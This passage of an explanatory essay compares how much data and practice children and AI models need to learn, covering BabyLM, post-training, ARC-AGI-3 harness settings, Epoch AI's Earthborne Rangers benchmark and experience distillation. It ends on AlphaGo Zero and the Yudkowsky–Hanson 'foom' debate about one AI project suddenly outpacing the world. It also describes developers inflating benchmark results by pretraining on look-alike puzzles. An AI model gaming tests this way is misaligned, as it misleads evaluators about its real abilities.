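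An adult who reads 250 words a minute covers 15,000 an hour, 7.5 times as many as Patel's child hears. Changing both the speed and the daily hours can change the answer elevenfold. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. At 24 hours a day, it would take 57,000 years.

The reading speed is useful for estimating how long a person would need to read the text. To compare a model with a child learning to talk, it is simpler to skip the conversion to years and divide the model's word count by the child's. The 15 trillion tokens contain as many words as 54,000 people together encounter by age 18.

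The human figure in that division is also uncertain, though much less so. Patel's rate implies nearly 12 million words a year, while Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children between two months and four years old hear a few million words a year from adults. A roughly threefold error matters little when the ratio is in the tens of thousands.

Pretraining also compresses time far more than training any of the game systems did. A model that learns from 15 trillion tokens in a 90-day run reads about 350,000 times faster than a person who never stops reading, which is more than five times the corresponding figure for OpenAI Five.

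### What a child sees

Children learn to talk while they watch, hold and taste the things people are talking about. By the time a child learns the word "spoon", she has been using one for months and only has to attach the name. A model that learns from text alone has to work out what a spoon is from the words that tend to appear near the word. A word count may therefore leave out most of what a child learns from.

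LeCun made this argument with numbers in 2024. He multiplied the fibres in both optic nerves by an assumed data rate and by the hours a child is awake before turning four:

**2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 petabytes**

A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, has received 20 terabytes of data. On this count, a four-year-old has already received about 57 times as much, and a twelve-year-old, at the same rate, about 170 times as much.

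The essay that estimated AlphaStar's 13,300 years of play corrects three of LeCun's inputs. First, LeCun assumed that each fibre from the retina carries 10 bytes (80 bits) a second. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from measurements of guinea pig retinal nerve cells that the human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or 10 bits a second per fibre. Second, the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% more information instead of doubling it. Third, the largest published training texts have grown to about 40 trillion tokens.

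The comparison also depends on how one measures the text. A token takes 2 bytes, or 16 bits, to store, but most tokens are partly predictable from the ones before. If each character carries about one bit of new information and a token has four characters, a token holds about 4 bits. The retinal figure is an estimate of information, not storage, so it is fairer to compare it with the 4 bits than with the 16.

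| Sight up to age 12 | Training text | Sight divided by text |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's rate, 3.45 petabytes | 10 trillion tokens, as stored | 170 |
| LeCun's rate, 3.45 petabytes | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 43 |
| Corrected rate, 0.3 petabytes | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 4 |
| Corrected rate, 0.3 petabytes | 40 trillion tokens, by information | 15 |

By the corrected estimate, a child's eyes deliver about 15 times as much information by age 12 as a large 2026 text collection contains. Hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position might double that. But the estimate is probably too high as a measure of new information, because it does not subtract longer-term repetition, such as the hours a child spends looking at the same rooms and faces.

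Other ways of counting give very different results. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, over 80 times the corrected rate for sight. At that rate, a twelve-year-old would have received more than 1,000 times as much data as the text contains. By contrast, Patel estimates that a person who grows up with all the senses takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far fewer than the model does.

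Patel does not show his working, but 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 per waking second. Many vision models use about that many to represent a single image, so his figure allows roughly one picture a second. By that count, 15 trillion tokens of text is 150 times as much data as a whole childhood, including everything taken in through the senses. The estimate in bits makes a childhood many times larger than the text. The disagreement is over how much of what reaches the eye a learner can use, which cannot be settled by counting tokens or bits.

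People who grow up without sight or hearing provide better evidence. Patel argues that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Byrnes makes the same argument about people born blind and deafblind people. He thinks sight supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain, though he acknowledges that the calculation is controversial.

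If he is right about the share, a person born blind receives less than 1% of the usual sensory data. By age 12 that is at most about 24 trillion bits, or about a seventh of the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. By these numbers, a blind child gets less data than a language model and still grows up as intelligent as a sighted child. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts what a child sees should count the images that frontier models train on.

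This reply is a strong argument against the claim that the quantity of sensory data explains human intelligence, but it bears less on whether such data makes learning faster. Blind children also handle objects such as spoons, and they learn from other people's descriptions of what they can't see. A small amount of experience with real objects may teach as much as a great deal of text, in which case the total number of bits would be a poor measure for sighted children too.

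### Evolution and the genome

Another defence of language models is that a newborn does not start from nothing. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of evolution are the human equivalent of pretraining, and childhood is only the last stage of training.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each letter of DNA took up a byte. But DNA has only four letters, so each needs just 2 bits, and the genome's 3 billion letters take up 0.75 gigabytes. The correction helps his argument. He puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each makes them more than 6,000 times larger than the genome.

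The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and the genome has 6 billion bits. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for every 25,000 connections, too few to specify how strong each should be. Patel concludes that people acquire those strengths during their own lives, as a network acquires its parameters in training, and that evolution supplied something more like the design of the learning process. He cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's main discovery was the brain's loss functions, the built-in signals that determine what it learns to get better at. Hunger, pain and curiosity may be such signals. Agent57's extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations was a simple version of curiosity.

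Patel's argument rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but a small genome can still save a learner a lot of experience. The assumption that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking takes few bits to encode, but a learner without it would need many examples to discover it. A few such assumptions helped EMPA match people on most of its simple games.

Whether to count evolution depends on what the comparison is for. A human childhood resembles Rerun, which OpenAI trained with the design it had worked out during the much longer original run, and evolution corresponds to that original run. An estimate of what it would take to produce a human learner from nothing would therefore have to include evolution, but it can be left out of an estimate of how much a learner gets out of each hour.

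### Training on a child's share of language

Researchers can also fix the amount of language and see what a model learns from it. The BabyLM Challenge, held annually since 2023, does this for text, as Atari 100k does for games. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, a person would take about eight and a half years to hear or read 100 million words, and about ten months for 10 million. The organisers supply text that is mostly transcribed speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, recorded conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English.

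The main test of grammar, called BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected the best results:

| Learner | Words of training text | Score |
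|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| People, judging alone | – | about 90% |
| People, judgments combined | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing ones. Training it on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points, which suggests that a model can learn much of basic grammar from a few million words.

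But models do worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting, which children learn despite rarely hearing them. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such constructions. On turning statements into questions, models scored barely above chance with any amount of training text up to 50 million words. Children handle sentence structure much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

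Bazin and colleagues also found that the kind of text made little consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do not learn as children do. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who include organisers of the challenge, are more positive, concluding from the first round that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by means that resemble a child's. The scores support both views, since a model can do well on common grammar and still fail on constructions that a five-year-old can handle.

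The latest findings report, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2025 round. A few models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. In the 100-million-word category, no entry beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the strongest version of GPT-BERT. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on tests of whether they understand the unwritten rules of conversation, such as giving neither too little information nor too much.

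For the 2026 round, the organisers added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese together. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best grammar scores on the competition's leaderboard in early May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. General knowledge has proved harder to learn from so little text. Models in the 2025 round scored only slightly above chance on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.5% on EWoK, the best result in the 100-million-word category at the time of submission.

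### How many times a word counts

*Right Tool, Right Job* and most other entries in the competition describe models that went through their text several times, so a word limit also needs a rule for repetition. The 2026 rules, listed in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), therefore limit both the amount of distinct text and the total number of words read. In the larger category, a model may train on 100 million words of distinct text and read a billion words in total, usually in ten passes. At Patel's rate, a billion words take 86 years of waking life, so a model can get a lifetime's exposure from a child's allowance of text.

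Entrants in 2023 and 2024 could repeat their text as often as they liked. The organisers then limited the number of passes after finding that more passes improved scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, accept that children may go back over things in memory but call hundreds of repetitions of everything implausible. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified the appeal to memory, and that an infant hears each sentence once. The same dispute arose over whether to count EfficientZero's imagined play.

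The best evidence that repetition matters comes from a study that trained models on sound instead of text. Uri Hasson's group at Princeton University recorded what eight children heard during their first thousand days and trained a separate model for each child, starting with no knowledge of language. *Science* published the work, and Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) describes it for Russian readers in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*. One part of each model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece from those before it. The models went through the recordings in chronological order. At the end of each simulated day, they went over that day's material again to imitate how the brain consolidates memories during sleep.

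The models took about a simulated year to learn to distinguish the sounds of English, then learned several thousand words almost as fast as real children do. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, and models that skipped the nightly review struggled to learn words even when they heard plenty of speech by day. The models therefore needed about as much experience as children to learn early vocabulary, provided that the nightly review counts as part of learning and not as extra experience. The experiment does not show that the models could hold a conversation or had mastered grammar.

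An earlier study, from 2024, used even less. Researchers at New York University trained a simple network on video from a camera on one baby's head, with transcripts of what people said. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, the camera captured about 250,000 words, or about 125 hours of speech at Patel's rate. The network learned to match some words with the right objects without built-in rules about language.

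*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) retells a feature from MIT Technology Review, and its headline claim rests on the feature's interviews with several researchers, not on a new experiment. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator". That is a fair description of the text such a model writes. But the BabyLM results show that a model of this size learns more than its writing suggests, because it can also tell most grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

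Part of a child's advantage may come from choosing what to learn. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland argues that children master language quickly because they seek out experiences, point at what interests them and adapt as they go. Attempts to give small models something similar have not yet worked. In the 2025 BabyLM round, models that learned from a larger model's feedback did no better than models trained only on text, and no model trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers have since merged the feedback and image categories into the main ones. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition for models that learn from both language and images, as infants do.

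### Experts and attempts after pretraining

Evolution and childhood could at most explain why models need trillions of tokens in pretraining. Patel's strongest argument is that models still need far more instruction than people after pretraining, even though they have by then read more than any person could. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred different professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model does.

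Developers call this later stage post-training, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model gets a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics or coding problem. It makes many attempts, and the program's scores serve as the reward. Patel says that GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, has the model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

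The method fails if none of the attempts succeed, so language models need examples of good work, much as AlphaStar needed human games. Developers pay people to write these examples. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data. The listings are for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who draft realistic reports on company mergers, and consultants who write market research, among others. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies that sell this data earn billions of dollars a year.

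The conversion into human years depends on how many times the model attempts each task. Mechanize estimates that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 6 years' worth of tasks, meaning the time a person would need to do them, presumably once each. At 500 attempts per task, which is within Patel's range, the same tasks would amount to 3,000 years of practice. Mechanize expects future runs to use 10,000 years' worth of tasks, which at 500 attempts each would amount to 5 million years, more than any of the figures for hearing the pretraining text.

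Patel also infers that data is what drives progress from how quickly competitors catch up. The research group Epoch AI found that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel argues that the gap would be longer if the leaders' advantage lay in training techniques, which are hard to copy. He concludes that the advantage must lie in data, because anyone can collect a model's answers and train on them. This is weaker evidence than the attempts per task, since techniques also spread when researchers publish them or move between companies.

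The hundreds of experts that companies hire may produce more data than a model needs. A developer that expects to sell a skill to millions of customers has little reason to find out whether ten experts would have been enough. The experts also cover many employers' habits and document types, while a new employee usually has to learn only one company's. Allowing for both would shrink Patel's gap, but a model would probably still need more than one teacher and a few exercises.

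His comparison applies to skills stored in a model's parameters during training. A trained model can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt, without further training, and a person wouldn't need much teaching to learn it either.

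## Unfamiliar games: how fast trained models learn during use

A model can learn a notation from one example in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Training can change the parameters only slightly at a time, because they also store everything else the network has learned, so a model usually needs many repetitions to learn a new tactic. During use, what the model has seen so far in the session goes into its context, the text it receives as input before each new token, and a rule that appears there once can affect its next move.

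Learning during use means improving through the context, or through notes the model writes for itself, while the parameters stay fixed. This resembles a person learning an unfamiliar game, who also starts with a trained brain and adds a few rules and a plan to what they already know. Training from random parameters lacks this similarity to human learning. OpenAI Five could not learn from one match to the next once its training had stopped. Unlike a person, who would still know the game days later, a model loses its context at the end of the session unless something saves it.

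### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games built to measure this kind of learning. François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation, a nonprofit, to test AI systems on puzzles that untrained people can solve. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Players have to work out for themselves what the controls do and what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

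Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers wanted people to finish within about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes.

The designers also tried to make the games require no prior knowledge beyond a few basics, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". As in the masked platform game of Dubey and colleagues, people cannot rely on familiar-looking objects.

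To guard against luck, the designers require that a million random moves not beat any level after the first. They also avoid repetition by treating two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The foundation scores players by how many actions they take, where an action is a move that affects the game. The score doesn't count a model's reasoning between moves, so it excludes imagined experience, as the two-hour limit on Atari does. The measure, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares an agent's actions on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time, then combines the results across games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game with no more actions than the baseline.

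OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester fell short of that standard, scoring 48% on the public games. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The score reflects both wasted moves and unfinished levels, so a model at 10% did not necessarily need ten times as many moves as a person.

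### From 0.51% to 99.9%

The best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the foundation examined 160 of their games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later.

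GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that carries the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, less than six months after the best models could barely play these games.

Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In one game it noted the current level, which way a central hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts. EMPA also guessed the rules and planned with them, but its designers gave it a rule language and a list of objects. Astra had neither and worked from a grid of colours. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he finds the result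 impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside knows the answer.

With the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the test cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7%, and the test cost only $26,098 because thinking more per move let Astra finish games in fewer actions, with fewer calls to the model. People also choose between trying things out and stopping to think, but the score counts only their actions.

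### What the setup carries over

A language model by itself remembers nothing between calls. The software around it, often called a harness, determines what text it receives each time. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was doing so badly on small puzzle games, and found two causes in the harness the foundation was using in July.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the early moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The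 score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan inside it. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
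|---|---|
| The foundation's July setup | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, long conversations summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure somewhat overstates Schema's performance. The researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, while a person gets only one first attempt. Anyone can also study the public games. But a second try alone can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%, so in July the model already had much of the ability to learn these games.

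ARC Prize now reports two setups separately. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses a company's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet has no objection to general-purpose settings if they are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. He accepted that comparisons would be less equal when companies use different settings, as long as the settings and costs are clear.

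The gap between the two setups has persisted in later models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores for the models released after Astra:

| Model | Released | Standard | Reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

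ARC Prize does not label the setup behind Fable's 97.7% in its list, but the score is so far above the model's standard score that it must come from a setup that carries more over. Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost matched Astra when it kept its reasoning and fell well behind when it didn't. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached 99.1% in November on the same list, again with no setup labelled.

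The setup that keeps the model's reasoning gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard setup discards that reasoning and leaves the model with a list of past moves and a few notes, so it measures how well the model picks out what is worth writing down. A game that takes a few minutes depends little on that skill if the model can keep its reasoning. The skill matters more in a job that lasts weeks, because the job will outgrow any context and only summaries and notes of the early part will remain.

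### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI tests learning over a longer period with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and it requires little spatial reasoning. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, it has a rulebook that the models receive, so the difficulty lies in playing well. One playthrough covers the first five days of the campaign, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

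Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game 30 times in a row. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their plays would count and encouraged them to take notes. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives.

The models kept making the same two mistakes. The first was a tactical one, taking too much damage. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. A careful player loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, which is closer to random play than to careful play, and this was still true after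 30 plays.

The models' second mistake was to try too few types of deck. Players build a 24-card deck before each play, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. These decks fall into 32 broad types, counting only a few of the main cards. Most plays were set aside for learning, so a sensible player would have tried many types, but the models used one type for between half and all of their practice plays. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more explicit guide helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models remained fairly limited by what their training had covered.

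The company then measured people under similar conditions. From mid-July to mid-August it recruited 15 players from the designers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Some already knew the game. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' interface. Each player could play ten times, with the last two plays scored, or declare early that the next two would be scored. Two players dropped out, leaving 13. A score of 10 earned a bonus labelled "better than AI", and 15 earned a larger one for expert performance. The highest score by any person so far is 21 out of 21. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now shows only this group's average and best scores, as lines on its charts.

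In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to an October update listed on *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the benchmark's designers. The card let a player skip much of the damage and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used it without recognizing its full potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. Epoch AI banned the card from September 22 to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could find one trick. Since Astra's release, the best models have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the top players.

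A high score alone does not show learning, because a model may simply start out better. Epoch AI therefore runs each model twice. In one run, the model has ten plays and the last two are scored. In the other, it has only two plays and has to do its best immediately. Both scores are the better of two plays, so the difference between them reflects the eight plays of practice and not extra chances at a lucky result:

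**learning score = best of the last two plays after eight practice plays − best of two plays without practice**

In July, the learning scores were zero or negative. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one experimental setting, and helped other frontier models complete two or three more. The eight practice plays would take a person 16 to 32 hours, at two to four hours each.

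It is hard to say whether people gain more from the same practice. A person cannot start fresh twice, so Epoch AI measured people's improvement as the best of their last two plays minus the best of their first two. This may overstate how fast people learn, because they knew that the early plays did not count and could have wasted them, though Epoch AI saw nobody doing so in the transcripts. The human group was also small and hand-picked, and it included players with earlier experience of the game, who had less left to learn.

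Two other results suggest that models still learn less from practice than they could. Epoch AI tried extending the runs from 10 plays to 18, but dropped the longer runs because the extra plays had so little effect, whereas a person may need dozens of plays to master the game. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI declined to prompt the models to tidy up their notes because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

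Scores here also depend on the settings, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A model's context fills up several times in each play, and the point at which the model summarises it can shift a score by one to three objectives. With a shorter context, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored lower by almost as much. Most gains from practice are no larger than this, so a learning score of two objectives is weak evidence of learning, and Opus 5.5's score of five is considerably stronger evidence.

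### Moving the lesson into the parameters

A model loses what it learned from eight plays of a board game if its notes are deleted. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such lessons permanent without further practice. They used 749 code-repair tasks and six text-adventure games.

The agent first attempts each task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in its context. A typical record has 60 to 600 turns and more than 80,000 tokens. On the software tasks, the agent succeeded 5.3% of the time without this record and 76.4% of the time with it. On the games, the record raised its average score from 18.5 to 45.6.

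The researchers then turned one model into a teacher and a student. The teacher has a digest of the whole record, while the student sees only the game or the code up to a given moment. At each recorded moment, the teacher reasons at length and picks the action it would now take, knowing how things turned out. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make that choice more likely:

**loss = −sum over recorded moments of log(probability the student gives to the teacher's choice)**

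Because the teacher stops after each choice, nobody has to find out what would have happened next, and the process needs no new attempts at the task. Gou and colleagues call it experience distillation. They measure how much of the benefit survives once the record is gone:

**share kept = (student's score − cold-start score) / (score with the record − cold-start score)**

| Method | Software tasks solved | Game score | Share kept, software | Share kept, games |
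|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% | −2.6% |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% | 93.4% |
| With the record in context | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% | 100% |

Training directly on the record barely helped, because it mostly teaches the model to repeat its early mistakes. The distilled model instead learned what it would have done with hindsight.

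Reinforcement learning needed far more attempts to achieve less. On the software tasks, PPO reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts as the distilled model needed to reach 51.4%. On the games, GRPO reached 29.9 with 57.2 times as many attempts as the distilled model. A sample here is a complete attempt at a task, so these ratios compare directly with the hundreds of attempts per task that Patel complains about. Gou and colleagues count every attempt in the reinforcement learning run, even if its best score came earlier, which makes the ratios somewhat too large. But reinforcement learning never reached the distilled model's score, so a comparison at equal skill, which is how Dorner defines sample efficiency, could give a larger ratio.

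The scores are for tasks that the agent had already practised. On the software tasks the record could include a successful repair, so part of the jump from 5.3% to 76.4% is the model reusing an answer it had found before, which the distilled model then had to reproduce from memory. The teacher's long reasoning at every recorded moment also uses computation that the count of attempts doesn't include, just as EfficientZero's count doesn't include its searches through old positions. Even so, the experiment gives trained models a way to keep what they learn in a few tries, which had been the main thing missing from the comparison with a person.

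### Whether earlier training counts

Astra's few hundred moves in a new game look quick only if its earlier training isn't counted. Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, was trained on text that would take a person 86,000 years to read, and developers follow that kind of training with large amounts of reinforcement learning. If all of this training is counted, learning during use is the last, short step of a very slow process.

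Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but a developer can make a model skilled at almost any test by giving it enough practice on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model generates new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. The loop can reach millions of puzzles. The model then needs to learn little or nothing during the real test, because it has already seen something close to every puzzle in it.

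The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence it cites a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles represent colours as digits, and in the trace Gemini 3 matched the digits to the correct colours, although the prompt had not named the puzzles or said which digit stood for which colour.

Applying the same method to the newer games would take little compute. The foundation aims for its game engine to run at 1,000 frames a second or more, so a million practice moves would take about 17 minutes. A million invented games at 20 minutes each would come to 38 years of human play, less than a day's worth of OpenAI Five's training. A developer that did this would have a model that learned new games quickly because it had already had decades of practice on games of that kind, and the count of its moves in the private games would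 include none of that practice.

One reason to leave out a model's earlier training is that human testers' earlier experience isn't counted either. A 30-year-old tester has been awake for about 175,000 hours, and nobody adds those to the 20 minutes spent on the game. Counting one learner's past but not the other's would tell us little about how fast either learns.

There is also the practical reason that a company doesn't have to pay for training again each time a trained model meets an unfamiliar task. An employer deciding whether a model can learn a new procedure wants to know how many examples it will need, and the length of its pretraining is irrelevant to that question. Where it works, quick learning during use also directly counters Patel's complaint that pretrained models need hundreds of experts.

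Both sides can be put into one sum if the earlier experience is shared among all the new tasks it helps with:

**experience per new task = earlier experience / number of new tasks + experience on the task itself**

Suppose the tester learns 1,000 new games and skills by the age of 30. Dividing the tester's experience equally among them gives about 175 hours each. A model that has read for 86,000 years, or 754 million hours, has 754 hours per task if it learns a million new tasks and 45 minutes per task if it learns a billion. Its hours per task fall below the person's at about 4.3 million tasks. At the 2,000 words an hour that Patel assumes a person hears and reads while growing up, reading the text would take 640,000 years, and the model would have to learn about 32 million tasks to match the person. These numbers are not absurd, because one trained model can serve many users at once, but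 answering the same kind of question a million times would count as one task.

After this sum, the dispute is about how many tasks outside its training a model can learn. If it learns quickly only near what it has practised, each new field needs its own data and verifiers, so the divisor stays small and the earlier training has to count. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this view of the reasoning models of early 2026. It says that their ability depends on how well their training covers a field, and that human reasoning is not limited in this way. Epoch AI interpreted its flat scores in July the same way. Scores on both benchmarks rose within months, which weakens the claim that such models cannot adapt, but better coverage in training could have produced much of the rise.

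Epoch AI's comparison of runs with and without practice comes closest to separating prior knowledge from learning during use. A model's prior knowledge of card games helps it equally in both runs, so subtracting one result from the other removes its effect. Opus 5.5's five extra objectives must come from what it learned during the eight practice plays, although its ability to learn this way came from earlier training.

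## Whether calendar time or experience matters more for takeoff

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A longer run of 40 days produced a version that beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

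AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and 29 million in its forty-day run. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) puts Lee Sedol's lifetime total at around 50,000 games, so the two runs were about 98 and 580 times as many. Most of the speed came from running games side by side. The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so if a game lasts 200 moves, the shorter run would have taken about 12 years with one game at a time. To finish it in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

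### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a takeoff in which one AI project suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, the need for a large stock of accumulated human knowledge, and of specialised parts built by many companies, would hold back any rapid gain. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge, used a simpler design than its predecessors, and played better. In two years, computer Go had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them. Yudkowsky had mostly based his case for foom on AI improving itself, but this very fast gain involved no self-improvement.

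Yudkowsky also expected sceptics to reply that Go can be played inside a computer, but the real world might contain many facts that a machine can learn only by observing it, however fast it thinks. He thought it dangerous to rely on this assumption, and asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

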